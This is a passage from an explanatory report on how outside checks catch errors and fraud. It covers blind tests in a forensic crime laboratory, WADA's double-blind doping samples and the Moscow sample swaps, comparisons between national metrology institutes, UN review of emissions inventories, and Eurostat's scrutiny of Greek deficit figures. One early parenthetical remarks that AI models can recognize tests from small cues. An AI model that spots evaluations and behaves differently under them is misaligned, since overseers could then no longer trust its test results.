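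By the end of 2018 the center had submitted 973 cases and completed 901. Forty of these were firearms checks in which the examiners knew they were taking part. Analysts recognized 51 of the other 861, or about 6 percent. Some noticed that the handwriting was too neat, or that several kits had consecutive case numbers. One fingerprint analyst found prints where nobody would naturally hold a crowbar. A firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it before. (AI models can also recognize tests from small cues.)

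The center offers a gift card to anyone who correctly reports a blind case and fines anyone who reports a real one $1. The quality division learns from each discovery and now disguises its handwriting. But the reward made analysts more alert to possible tests. The count of 51 depends on analysts reporting what they noticed, so the true figure could be higher.

Hundl and colleagues report that all 901 cases were satisfactory, and that the few unexpected answers came from mistakes in preparing the samples. In one case, the quality division had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both. But the tests did reveal two faults in procedure: an analyst captured only parts of some text messages from a phone, and a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box for a fingerprint examination. The center changed its procedures after each fault. An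 open test limited to analysis would not have revealed the second one.

About 810 cases remain after excluding the recognized cases and the open firearms checks. These had no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 270 at 95 percent confidence, and higher if real cases are harder than invented ones.

"Satisfactory" also covers answers that do not settle the question. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 51 blind cases in which examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never wrongly declared a match or wrongly ruled one out. But of 529 comparisons with a definite right answer, they called 225, or 43 percent, inconclusive. The rate was 31 percent when the items came from the same gun and 74 percent when they did not. The center had made some of the evidence difficult on purpose,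 and an honest "inconclusive" is better than a guess. However, if an error rate leaves these answers out, a suspect can learn little from it about the chance that an examiner would clear them.

In 2018 the center spent about $30,000 on supplies for blind tests, nearly all of it on blood tubes, and about $28,000 on open tests. The blind tests also used drugs and guns that the police were going to destroy, which cost the center almost nothing. These figures don't include staff time. Five people in the quality division share the work, and Hundl and colleagues recommend at least two full-time staff for such a program.

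Few other crime laboratories have followed. According to Mejia and colleagues, the share of US forensic laboratories using blind tests fell from over 20 percent in 2002 to 10 percent in 2014. That year, 39 percent of federal laboratories used them, compared with 5 to 8 percent of state and local ones. Directors worry about the cost, and that lawyers could use a failed test against the laboratory in court.

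### Double-blind samples in anti-doping

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits about 30 laboratories to test athletes' urine and blood. It calls a sample "blind" when the laboratory knows it is a test but not what is in it, which most other fields would call an open test. Its "double-blind" samples are disguised as athletes' samples. *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework* (Meija and Barroso, 2023) gives the yearly quota as 15 blind and 5 double-blind samples.

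WADA sends double-blind samples through the anti-doping organizations that collect samples from athletes. These organizations mix the double-blind samples into their own testing programs and deliver them with the usual custody records. Under WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2021), the laboratory enters the results in the same database as athletes' results. A version written for 2027 also allows double-blind samples during major events such as the Olympics. Under that version, a laboratory that misses a drug in three test samples within a year, for unrelated reasons, can lose its accreditation.

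Five samples a year are enough to expose a generally incompetent laboratory, but not one that cheats occasionally. Suppose a laboratory hides one positive result in ten at random, and all five double-blind samples contain a banned drug. The chance that it hides at least one of the five results is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If it chooses which results to hide based on whose samples they are, the chance may be close to zero.

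### Sample swapping in Moscow

The Moscow anti-doping laboratory chose in this way while it held WADA accreditation. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA appointed to investigate, described two methods in his 2016 reports. In the first, the laboratory told Russia's sports ministry about positive results before reporting them. A deputy minister decided which athletes to protect, and the laboratory reported their samples as negative.

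In the second method, the laboratory replaced the urine itself. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where the Moscow laboratory's director ran the testing, staff passed athletes' bottles at night through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. Officers of Russia's security service had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps. They replaced the contents with clean urine the athletes had provided months earlier, and the bottles went back for testing. McLaren found that swapping later became routine in Moscow.

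A double-blind sample would probably not have exposed either method. In Sochi, athletes sent officials the numbers of their bottles, so the swappers knew which ones to look for. A WADA sample's number would not have been among them, so the laboratory could have tested it honestly and reported the correct result. To catch the laboratory, WADA would have needed a bottle that appeared to belong to a protected athlete, which would have required help from an athlete or official inside the scheme. The same problem would arise at Millbrook if it altered results only for the factory, because disguised samples from the waterworks would all come back correct.

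Remeasurement by another laboratory could have exposed the first method, because the drug was still in the bottle. The laboratory's director evidently understood this, since an independent commission that WADA set up found that he had destroyed 1,417 samples in December 2014, after WADA had told the laboratory in writing to preserve samples. Remeasurement for drugs alone would not have exposed the second method, because those bottles contained clean urine. A checker would have had to find out whose urine it was and whether anyone had opened the bottle.

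People inside the system exposed the fraud. Vitaly Stepanov, a former employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, and his wife Yuliya, a runner, described systematic doping in a German television documentary in December 2014. WADA suspended the laboratory in November 2015, after its commission reported. The laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, then told *The New York Times* about the Sochi swaps in May 2016. McLaren's experts later found physical evidence that supported his account, including scratches inside bottle caps, salt levels that a human body could not have produced, and DNA that did not match the athlete's.

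## Comparing national measurement institutes

Millbrook found its bias by measuring a reference sample labeled 10.0 µg/L of lead. A figure like that usually traces back to a national metrology institute, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States. If the institute is wrong, the laboratories that rely on it will all be wrong in the same direction, and a proficiency test whose assigned value comes from the same institute will not reveal the error. No higher laboratory can correct the institutes, so they compare their measurements with each other.

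### What the 1999 arrangement added

These comparisons are older than most of the institutes. In 1889 the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, reported how far each country's copies of the meter and kilogram differed from the international prototypes (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025, *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System*). But countries that shared a unit were not obliged to trust each other's measurements. A German buyer of a Brazilian water meter, for example, could still insist on having it calibrated again in Germany.

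In October 1999 the directors of institutes from 38 countries, along with two international organizations, signed an arrangement to recognize each other's standards and calibration certificates. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises the BIPM, drew up this Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA). *Practical Experience of the CIPM MRA* (Redgrave, 2006), written from inside the United Kingdom's institute, describes the arrangement as resting on three pillars.

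One pillar is a program of comparisons. Key comparisons test the main techniques in each field, and supplementary comparisons cover other needs, such as a particular kind of instrument. Another pillar is a public list of capability claims. Each claim describes a service the institute routinely offers, the range it covers and the uncertainty the customer can expect. Other institutes in the same region review the claim before reviewers from other regions do. The last pillar is a quality system, meaning documented procedures for running the laboratory, which outsiders also review. Only a minority of institutes had a formal quality system in 1999.

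The pillars depend on each other. A comparison tests a few measurements on one occasion, but a customer wants to know about the certificate an institute will issue next month. The institute's claim is a written statement of what it promises in everyday work, which reviewers can check against the comparison results. The quality system gives some assurance that staff work to the same standard between comparisons. However, institute directors signed the arrangement, not governments, so it does not legally bind a regulator to accept a foreign certificate.

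### From protocol to publication

Four institutes can check whether their standards for water flow agree by sending a flow meter from one to the next. Each institute runs water through the meter at what its own equipment measures as 100 liters per minute, and reports the meter's reading. If the readings differ by more than the uncertainties allow, the standards do not agree.

BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the procedure. A committee of specialists in the field approves the comparison, and one institute acts as the pilot laboratory. The pilot writes a protocol that covers how to handle the meter, when to report, which sources of uncertainty to consider and how to calculate the reference value, against which all the results are judged. The protocol does not specify how the institutes should produce their flow, because the comparison is testing this. The pilot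 then checks that the meter is stable and measures it again during its tour of the institutes to see whether it has drifted. The tour should normally last no more than 18 months.

Each institute reports to the pilot within six weeks of the end of its measurement period. The report must include an uncertainty budget, which lists every source of uncertainty and its size. The pilot leaves out any result that arrives without one.

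Suppose four institutes report 100.02, 99.99, 100.01 and 100.12, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.02. The last result looks odd, so the pilot asks the fourth institute to check it for numerical errors, without saying how large the apparent error is or whether the result is too high or too low. If the institute finds no numerical error, the result stands. An institute that knew its result was 0.11 too high could search its calculations until it found a reason to subtract 0.11. Without that information, it can still find a misplaced decimal point, but it would not know which way to adjust its result to match the others.

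Only then does the pilot circulate Draft A, which lists each result with the institute's name and is confidential to the participants. The fourth institute can now see that its result differs from the others. It can still correct reporting errors, such as a wrong unit or a typing mistake, but it can't withdraw its result because of the disagreement unless the cause lies outside the laboratory, such as a faulty meter. Changing or removing a measured value for any other reason requires the agreement of all participants and clear evidence that the meter failed or that something else made the comparison invalid. BIPM guidance for comparisons of length also requires the report to describe any change made after the first Draft A, so readers can see which corrections an institute made after it saw the other results.

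Once all participants have agreed on Draft A, it becomes Draft B and goes to the committee. The measured values are then no longer confidential, but the reference value and each institute's distance from it stay confidential until the committee approves them. The Final Report then appears in a public database.

These rules make it hard to adjust a result after seeing the official draft, but they leave two gaps. The pilot receives everyone's results and usually measures the meter itself, so it could adjust its own result unless it had already submitted that result to someone else. Participants who know each other well could also compare readings privately before reporting.

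### Calculating the reference value

Bich, Cox and colleagues (2002), in *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data*, recommend a weighted mean as the reference value if the results are consistent with each other. If institute i reports xᵢ with a standard uncertainty of uᵢ, then:

x_ref = Σ(xᵢ / uᵢ²) / Σ(1 / uᵢ²)

u(x_ref) = 1 / √Σ(1 / uᵢ²)

An institute that states half another's uncertainty gets four times the weight. In the flow comparison, all four uncertainties are equal, so the weighted mean is the ordinary average, 100.035, with a standard uncertainty of 0.02/√4 = 0.01.

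The chi-squared test then checks whether the results scatter more than their stated uncertainties can explain:

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x_ref)² / uᵢ²

For the four institutes:

χ² = (0.015² + 0.045² + 0.025² + 0.085²) / 0.02² ≈ 25

The χ² for these four results is far above 7.8, a level it would exceed only 5 percent of the time if the stated uncertainties were right and the errors normally distributed.

Each institute's outcome is its degree of equivalence, which consists of its deviation from the reference value and the expanded uncertainty of that deviation:

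dᵢ = xᵢ − x_ref

U(dᵢ) = 2 √(uᵢ² − u(x_ref)²)

Uncertainties are normally combined by adding their squares, but the sign here is a minus because the institute's own result has pulled the average toward itself, which makes the deviation smaller than it would otherwise be. If the pilot calculates the reference value without that institute's result, the two figures are independent and the sign becomes a plus. The institute's own stated uncertainty determines how large a deviation is acceptable, as with the En number in a proficiency test but not with a z-score.

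If the fourth institute's result stays in the average, its deviation is 0.085 with an expanded uncertainty of 0.035. The second institute's result, 99.99, also looks wrong, with a deviation of −0.045 and the same expanded uncertainty. It agrees well with the first and third results, but the fourth has pulled the reference value away from all three.

Without the fourth institute, the reference value is 100.007 with a standard uncertainty of 0.0115. The other three results now pass the χ² test easily, with a value of 1.2 against a limit of 6.0. The fourth institute's deviation is 100.12 − 100.007 = 0.113, about two and a half times its expanded uncertainty of 2√(0.02² + 0.0115²) = 0.046.

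A participant that understates its uncertainty can pull a weighted mean towards its own result. If the fourth institute had stated an uncertainty of 0.005 instead of 0.02, it would have received 16 times the weight of each of the others, and the reference value would have moved to 100.10. The results would still have failed the chi-squared test, but the reference value would have been close to the odd result. The committee for acoustics and vibration, CCAUV, debated the proposed guidelines at length, and a delegate from NIST argued strongly against the weighted mean.

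### One bad result or too much confidence

The three institutes that agree may share a flaw, as the laboratories with the faulty calibration solution did, and the fourth may be right. The arithmetic alone is therefore not enough reason to remove the fourth.

CCQM's *Estimation of a consensus KCRV and associated Degrees of Equivalence* (2013), guidance from the committee for chemistry and biology, does not allow a value to be removed at the screening stage just because it is odd. Either someone must find an actual error in procedure or reporting, or the institute must agree to stay out of the reference value. If a working group later chooses to reject outliers automatically, the guidance calls for a confidence level of at least 99 percent and the removal of no more than 20 percent of the values. The flow comparison could not use automatic rejection, because excluding even one of its four institutes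 would remove 25 percent of the values.

The working group could look for a physical explanation, such as a pipe fitting at the fourth institute that disturbs the flow through the meter. If it finds none, it could use the median as the reference value, as Bich and colleagues suggest for discrepant results that nobody can correct. The simple median here is 100.015, which the fourth result hardly affects. Even if the group excludes the fourth institute's result when calculating the reference value, the report still includes that result and gives the institute a degree of equivalence.

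If the results were instead 99.95, 100.00, 100.06 and 100.09, with the same stated uncertainties, χ² would be about 29, and the pilot could remove any one result and the other three would still fail the test. No single institute accounts for the disagreement, so the most likely explanation is that most of them have understated their uncertainties, perhaps because they all overlooked the same effect. The meter might also have changed between visits. The ordinary average is a sensible reference value here, but its standard uncertainty should be calculated from the actual scatter of the results, which gives 0.03 instead of the 0.01 implied by the stated uncertainties.

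CCQM considers such inconsistency more likely when the substance, concentration or method is new to the participants. If the disagreement is severe, it advises setting no reference value and investigating the cause. Some groups have set no reference value for other reasons. *A Survey of Key Comparisons* (Hornikova and Guthrie, 2006) mentions a temperature comparison whose participants feared that readers would mistake a reference value for a new definition of the international temperature scale.

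The choice of statistical method also gives participants some scope to influence the outcome, because different methods can favor different institutes. Under the 2021 rules, the pilot should describe its method in the protocol, before anyone has results. Possolo (2021), in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, explains a task group's proposal to agree in advance only on how to choose the method, and to choose it after seeing the data. This would avoid using a weighted mean for results that do not suit it. But participants would then know which institutes each option favors, so the advance agreement would need to be fairly specific.

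Institutes' results often disagree. Pavese (2015), in *Key comparisons*, examined 339 of the top-level comparisons finished by November 2012 and found that only about a quarter had no inconsistencies. In 59 percent, at least two participants had expanded uncertainty ranges that did not overlap. Pavese mainly blames systematic effects that institutes did not know about or estimated badly.

Some of these cases must be due to chance. If ten participants all state correct uncertainties, at least one pair of results will fail to overlap about one time in eight, and some comparisons contain dozens of sets of results. But Hornikova and Guthrie's survey of 85 comparisons also suggests that institutes judge their uncertainties very differently. The largest stated uncertainty was often less than four or five times the smallest, but in quite a few cases it was 10 to 15 times as large, and in one case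 more than 300 times.

### What institutes do about a discrepancy

In 2013 EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, ran a trial comparison of aerosol electrometers, which measure the electric charge carried by tiny particles in air. Salzenstein and colleagues report that some laboratories' results differed from the reference value by more than their stated uncertainties allowed, which suggested that those uncertainties were too small. The participants reviewed their uncertainty budgets and identified other possible sources of error, including electrical noise in the instruments and errors in their air flow rates.

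Two worldwide key comparisons followed, in 2017 and 2024. Many institutes had become more accurate and stated more realistic uncertainties, and their results agreed with the reference values. Agreement alone would have been weaker evidence of progress because, as with En, stating a large uncertainty makes agreement easy to achieve.

Sometimes a single fault explains a laboratory's discrepant results. In a European comparison of phase noise, a kind of instability in electronic signals, published in 2006, one laboratory's results at 5 megahertz were far from everyone else's. It investigated and found a technical problem. Other participants changed their equipment after discussing the differences. The comparison involved industrial and research laboratories and took place outside the formal arrangement, but it shows why a laboratory might want to learn of problems with its own equipment.

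Under the arrangement, if a national institute's result conflicts with its published capability claim, the regional organization has 90 days to send the committee a plan for correcting the problem. If the plan has not worked within six months of the problem's discovery, the organization must ask for the claim to appear in gray in the public database, which marks it as suspended. An institute that thinks its result was unrepresentative can request a new comparison with the pilot or another participant, but the new result does not replace the old one.

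The fourth institute in the flow comparison could repair its equipment and show in a new comparison that the repair worked, or it could keep its equipment as it is and report a larger uncertainty. To cover a deviation of 0.113, it would have to raise its standard uncertainty from 0.02 to about 0.056, and customers who needed a smaller uncertainty would have to use another institute.

### What it costs and how the institutes cut the work

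In November 2026 the database held 1,290 key comparisons, 786 supplementary comparisons and 26,448 capability claims from 262 participants, according to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*.

Institutes normally pay for their own measurements, and the pilot pays for organizing the comparison and supplying the traveling standard. Most of the burden is skilled labor. Redgrave warned as early as 2006 that the level of work was unsustainable. Few institutes could act as pilot, and some popular comparisons had to include more than 20 participants. Because institutes take turns measuring, each additional participant makes the comparison longer, and the results may be out of date by the time it ends. Reviewing claims was also slow, and some took years to be published.

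After 15 years, several institute directors asked for a review. The member states agreed to one in November 2014, and a workshop followed in October 2015. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) set out nine recommendations. When one standard travels from institute to institute, a worldwide comparison should typically include no more than three institutes from each region. Those institutes then take part in a regional comparison, which links the other institutes to the worldwide reference value.

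The working group also wanted each comparison to support as wide a range of claims as the science allowed, and each claim to cover as many services as possible. It wanted reviewers to focus on the claims where a mistake would matter most. It wanted institutes to stop judging success by the number of their claims and look instead at the share of their services that the claims cover.

Most of the changes were in place by the end of 2018, according to the BIPM's own account in OECD's *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*. A new database, introduced in October 2019, let institutes submit, review and publish claims in one place instead of transferring the data by hand. By 2022 the median review took less than 100 days, and delays in completing key comparisons had halved, according to BIPM's *CIPM MRA* (2022).

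The growth in claims has also slowed. The total rose by about a third between 2006 and 2016, from 18,000 to 24,000, but by only about a tenth in the following decade. The reforms probably helped slow it, although growth would have slowed anyway once the established institutes had listed their main services. Reviewers still received 311 new or revised chemistry and biology claims in their 2026 cycle, and BIPM notes that many institutes are submitting more and more claims. A thermometry group's agenda from BIPM lists difficulties and delays in reviewing claims over the last two years.

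### Why the participants have little reason to lie

Unlike the factory near Millbrook, a national institute does not avoid a fine by reporting that a flow meter reads 100.01 instead of 100.12. If the institute's flow standard is wrong, the error passes to water meters throughout the country. The institute needs to know about the error, and a comparison is one of the few ways to find it.

The main temptation for a national measurement institute is to look more capable than it is, because a small stated uncertainty impresses customers and the ministry that funds it. Redgrave warned against letting the list of claims become a marketing tool. Key comparisons are well suited to catching this, because an institute that states too small an uncertainty is more likely to have a result that is inconsistent with the reference value, and the results are published under each institute's name.

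These comparisons are less suited to catching special treatment, because the institutes know they are being tested. Pavese argues that a comparison should show the accuracy an institute normally achieves with its best standards, not the result of an exceptional effort. It is impossible to tell from the meter's readings which of the two they represent, so that check is left to the reviewers of the quality system, who see the institute's procedures and records.

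A participant with a strong motive to lie could measure the traveling standard honestly and still falsify its customers' results.

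## Reviewing submitted reports with outside experts

Expert reviewers examine the figures that a country or company routinely reports, which a comparison of measurement standards does not cover. They can question the people who compiled the report, but they do not normally take measurements themselves.

Greenhouse gas inventories rely heavily on review by outside experts because nobody can meter a whole country's emissions. Compilers calculate emissions source by source, multiplying the amount of activity by an emission factor, the quantity of gas released per unit of activity. Countries follow a common method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate.

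Suppose a country makes 10 million metric tons of clinker, the main ingredient of cement. Heating limestone to make clinker releases about 0.52 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of clinker, so the country should report about 5.2 million tons from this source, but it reports 4.0 million.

### From the first questions to the final report

The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) picks the review team from a list of experts that governments have nominated. Nobody reviews their own country. Two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, run the team. Reviews worked this way under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrialized countries' emissions, and the 2015 Paris Agreement kept the arrangement.

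Reviewers start with checks that need only the report. They divide the reported emissions by the reported activity. For the clinker, this gives 0.40 tons of carbon dioxide per ton, which is too low for ordinary limestone and out of line with other countries. They also look for sudden jumps between years and for sources the country has but did not report. Then they send written questions. The country may have a good answer, for example that its plants make some of their clinker from slag, which releases less carbon dioxide. Or it may discover that it left out two plants.

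*Technical Expert Review* (2026), a set of training slides from Transparency Partnership, describes four review formats. In a desk review, the experts work from their own offices. In a centralized review, they meet in one place, usually Bonn. In an in-country review, the team spends about a week with the compilers, so it can ask to see the spreadsheet behind the 4.0 million and talk to the person who built it. A simplified review consists mostly of standard checks by the secretariat.

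After the review week, the country can send more information. The team writes a draft, the country comments on it, and the team decides what to change before the secretariat publishes the final report.

### When reviewers could replace the number

At the end of the week, Kyoto teams gave the country a list of unresolved problems, known as the "Saturday paper". The country had six weeks to explain its estimate or send a better one. If it did neither, the team could replace the country's estimate with its own, a step called an adjustment.

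For the clinker, the team would first apply the IPCC's standard method and get 5.2 million tons. It would then multiply this by a factor to make the estimate conservative. For years in which the emissions limit applied, the factor ranged from 1.02 for well-understood sources to 1.37 for the most uncertain ones. At 1.02, the clinker would enter the accounts at about 5.3 million tons. For the base year, usually 1990, the factors were below 1, because higher emissions in that year gave a country a larger allowance.

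The factors kept a country from benefiting from a gap that reviewers had noticed, and countries usually preferred to send a better estimate. But the team would still have taken the 10 million tons of clinker from the country's own statistics, so an adjustment could correct a bad calculation but not a false production figure.

Unresolved problems went to the enforcement branch of the Protocol's Compliance Committee, a ten-member body that worked much like a court. It could suspend a country from emissions trading, in which countries bought and sold parts of their allowances. It could do this, for example, if the country had no working national system for compiling its inventory, or if adjustments together raised a year's total by more than 7 percent.

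Greece was the first country to lose its trading rights. An expert team visited Athens in April 2007 to review the report that would set Greece's allowance. The environment ministry was moving the inventory work from one scientific contractor to another, and the reviewers doubted that the new arrangement had enough skilled staff or capacity to deliver on time. Greece did not settle those doubts, and in December the team raised a formal question about the national system in its final report.

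The enforcement branch held a hearing in March 2008, where Greece defended its new arrangements. On April 17 the branch declared Greece in non-compliance, suspended it from trading and gave it three months to submit a plan. Another expert team went to Athens in September and found the system working, and on November 13 the branch restored Greece's rights.

Doubts about the people and procedures behind the inventory were enough for the reviewers to act, even without proof that any emissions figure was false. In the same years, the European Union's statisticians had similar doubts about Greece's public finances but had no comparable power to act on them.

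### Review without penalties

Under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target, and reviewers cannot replace its figures. They can make a "recommendation" where a country has not met a binding reporting rule, and an "encouragement" where the rule is optional.

UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025) shows how far reviewers defer to the country. If a country uses the simplest method for one of its largest sources and documents that it lacks the resources for a better one, reviewers only encourage it to improve. Countries must also focus on the policies that affect emissions most, and reviewers accept a country's statement that its list does this unless clear evidence contradicts it.

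Some countries have targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) tells review teams not to judge whether those conditions were met, because that is for the country to judge.

The Agreement's compliance committee can take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a country's reports only with that country's consent, and it cannot suspend or fine anyone. In May 2026 the committee was still working with the lead reviewers to define "significant and persistent".

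The gentler approach is practical because a country that risks no penalty has less reason to hide a weakness, and many countries are reporting at this level of detail for the first time. Countries that had gone through a review told the secretariat that it helped them find gaps and improve their methods, according to UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025). This feedback is good evidence that countries welcome the reviews but weak evidence that their figures are right, since a country with something to hide could also be pleased with a polite review.

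### The people and money behind the reviews

By the end of 2025, the secretariat had held 50 reviews under the Paris Agreement with more than 300 experts, according to a UN announcement republished by EnviroNews Nigeria. A UNFCCC list shows 32 more between January and May 19, 2026. The team traveled to the country in 65 of these 82 reviews. Countries had submitted 129 reports by February 2026, according to Transparency Partnership's *Transparency Outlook*, so dozens had still not been reviewed. The next round of reports is due at the end of December 2026.

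A review week is only part of a review. By September 30, 2025, the UNFCCC had completed 40 review weeks but published only 11 final reports.

Experts are the scarcest resource for these reviews. The 29 reviews in the first half of 2025 used 225 experts, nearly eight each, according to UNFCCC's *Technical Reviews Advance Climate Transparency and Reporting Capacity*. Growing numbers of experts from developed countries have turned down invitations because of limited funding and competing work, which makes it harder to assemble teams with the required balance. In 2025 the lead reviewers asked governments to pay for their experts' participation and to release them from their normal duties for the whole review, not just the review week.

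Suppose each of eight experts spends three weeks on a review, at €2,000 a week in salary and €2,500 for travel. The review costs 8 × (€6,000 + €2,500) = €68,000, not counting the secretariat's staff or any translation. Fifty reviews cost €3.4 million, which is modest for an international treaty, but they also take 1,200 weeks, or about 25 working years, from specialists who already have other jobs.

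The reviews also depend on voluntary contributions. The lead reviewers' conclusions repeatedly make plans for further reviews conditional on extra money. According to UNFCCC's *Budget performance for the biennium 2024–2025 as at 31 December 2025* (2026), the secretariat spent all of its €74.1 million core budget for 2024–2025, but only €94.8 million of the €232.3 million budget for activities that rely on voluntary funding. That gap does not measure a shortage of money for reviews, because the fund covers many other projects and some may have run late.

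Alma Jean, who leads the secretariat's planning unit, describes in *Acquired experience and lessons learned from 2024 and 2025 reviews* how the secretariat now saves on travel by giving priority to reviewers from the same region. In May 2026 it reviewed Burkina Faso, Malawi, Niger and Rwanda together in Kigali. For the simplified reviews of industrialized countries' inventories in 2027, the lead reviewers want to check consistency over only the latest five years. This would save work, but a reviewer could miss an old error that still distorts the long-term trend.

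Reviewed countries are short of staff too. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), more than 20 countries report relying on a few trained people, and many depend heavily on foreign consultants. When a consultant leaves, there may be nobody who can explain a reported figure, such as the 4.0 million for clinker.

### Ten visits to Athens

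European Union countries report their government deficit and debt twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. A deficit above 3 percent of gross domestic product can start a disciplinary procedure, so a finance ministry may gain from reporting a low one.

In 2004 Eurostat found that Greece had misreported its figures on eleven issues. Corrections raised the reported deficit for 2003 from 1.7 to 4.6 percent of GDP. For earlier years the largest error was in military spending. The authorities had claimed to have full information on deliveries of military equipment, but the information was confidential and they had recorded only a small part of the cost.

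Eurostat then gave Greece more attention than any other member state. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) records ten visits and five formal reservations, which are public warnings that Eurostat attaches to doubtful figures. These checks corrected some errors. In 2008, reviewers followed up a mismatch of 0.6 percent of GDP in the 2007 accounts, and Greece raised its reported 2007 deficit from 2.8 to 3.5 percent of GDP.

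In April 2009 Eurostat accepted Greece's reported deficit for 2008, which was 5.0 percent of GDP. On October 2, two days before a general election, Greece raised the figure to 5.6 percent. On October 21, under a new government, Greece raised it again to 7.7 percent and also raised its figure for 2009 from 3.7 to 12.5 percent.

The 12.5 percent figure was a forecast, because the year had not ended. The Commission attributed the increase to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions. Eurostat does not check forecasts, so the review failed on the 2008 deficit, which was reported as €6.3 billion higher in October than in April.

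| Reason for the change to the 2008 deficit | Increase (€ million) | European Commission's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Interest left out | 450 | Deliberate misreporting |
| Money from closed government accounts counted as revenue | 300 | Deliberate misreporting |
| Receipts from canceled swaps (financial contracts) counted as revenue | 210 | Deliberate misreporting |
| Tax revenue lower than estimated | 650 | Probably an error of method |
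| Social security and local government | 600 | Greece's explanation insufficient |
| Transfer to an electricity company's pension fund | 710 | Major doubts about the revision |
| Hospital debts added on October 21 | 2,500 | Wrong decision on method |
| Other changes | 892 | Mixed |

The three items that the Commission called deliberate total €960 million, about 15 percent of the revision. The true share may be larger, because several other items remained unexplained. The Commission also found other deliberate misreporting. For example, the statistical service had left out about €1 billion of unpaid hospital bills over several years.

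The tax and interest items show how the Commission distinguished an error from a lie. When the statistical service reported in the spring of 2009, it did not yet have the tax receipts for January and February, which belong in the previous year's accounts. It had to estimate them, and its estimate was too high. For the interest, the government's debt office had calculated the correct figure, €495 million, by March, but the General Accounting Office, which the debt office was part of, reported €45 million.

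Poor bookkeeping made the two harder to tell apart. Greek officials sometimes passed figures to each other by phone, without a written record. When Eurostat asked how Greece had recorded the transfer to the pension fund, the statistical service and the General Accounting Office gave contradictory answers.

The largest item also shows that an upward revision can be wrong. The new government's finance ministry told the statistical service to add €2.5 billion of hospital debts to the 2008 deficit. The ministry gave no evidence for putting the whole amount in that year, and the statistical service objected. A new government can gain by moving costs into its predecessor's term. Without this entry, the 2008 deficit would have been about 6.7 percent. The head of the statistical service said the General Accounting Office had first supplied that same figure.

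### What Eurostat could not see

Eurostat had asked about hospital debts before it accepted the April figures, and Greece replied with official documents in which the health ministry certified the amounts. Eurostat did not receive the hospitals' own survey answers, which showed larger debts.

After the 2004 scandal, the Commission proposed giving Eurostat broader access to information, but in 2005 the member states granted only part of it. Eurostat could make special visits to investigate methods only where it saw substantial risks, and the visits had to stay within the "purely statistical domain". It dealt mainly with the offices that compiled the report and had no power to audit the ministries and hospitals that supplied the numbers. The Commission acknowledged that the rules assumed good faith and made no provision for fraud.

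Greece had also agreed to a plan for improving its statistics and had carried out most of it by 2009. The plan covered surveys, classifications and other technical matters. The Commission conceded that even full compliance would not have prevented deliberate misreporting.

A Greek citizen complained that Eurostat should have audited the figures anyway, arguing that an office with the power to amend a country's data must also have the power to check them. In 2011 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, saw merit in this argument but found no maladministration. Eurostat had made a reasonable case that it lacked audit powers and had used the powers it did have with care.

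By then the rules had changed. *Excessive deficit procedure* (European Parliament, 2010) summarizes the Commission's February 2010 proposal for a right to examine public accounts directly where there were substantial doubts. The amendment that member states adopted that year let Eurostat see government bodies' accounts and the detailed records behind them, and made officials accountable for the data they reported. These powers were "audit-like", though Eurostat did not formally become an auditor.

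Eurostat visited Greece in March 2011, after the change, and its report, *EDP dialogue visit to Greece* (2011), lists 27 follow-up actions, many with deadlines. Greece's new statistical authority, ELSTAT, had to compare its own survey of ministries' unpaid bills with the General Accounting Office's data and resolve any differences. When a state fund for supporting banks was reluctant to supply data, Eurostat told ELSTAT to use its legal powers to get them. Most of the actions still concerned classification and method, but the reviewers now compared sources instead of relying on a certificate.

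### Fines and the fight over the new figures

In November 2011 the EU gave itself the power to fine a euro country up to 0.2 percent of GDP for misreporting its deficit or debt, deliberately or through serious negligence. The power came too late for the Greek figures of 2009. In 2015 the EU's member states used it for the first time, fining Spain €18.93 million because the Valencia region had left health spending out of its accounts. Spain challenged the fine and lost. Austria was fined in 2018 over debt figures from the state of Salzburg.

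Both cases began with a regional government, but the national government received the fine, which gives national governments a reason to check their regions. Spain's fine was small for a deterrent, at roughly 1 percent of the possible maximum of about €2 billion.

Greek courts pursued the official who had revised the country's deficit figures. Andreas Georgiou, a former International Monetary Fund statistician, took charge of ELSTAT, the national statistics agency, in 2010. That November it put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent of GDP, partly because it now counted several loss-making public companies as part of the government. Eurostat accepted the figure without reservation. Critics, including a former member of ELSTAT's board, accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit and so helping to justify harsh spending cuts.

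Greek courts eventually dismissed the charges of inflating the deficit. But in 2017 an appeals court convicted Georgiou of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without the board's approval, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction the next year. The verdict concerned who could release the figures, not whether they were right.

The critics were right that a revision can serve a political purpose, as the hospital entry of October 2009 suggests, but that entry came before Georgiou's appointment, and the Commission had objected to it. The case for the 2010 figures is much stronger, because Eurostat accepted them after gaining access to the underlying accounts. The prosecution may have made review harder, since a statistician who expects to be tried for correcting a figure has a good reason not to correct it.

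### Catching a false figure

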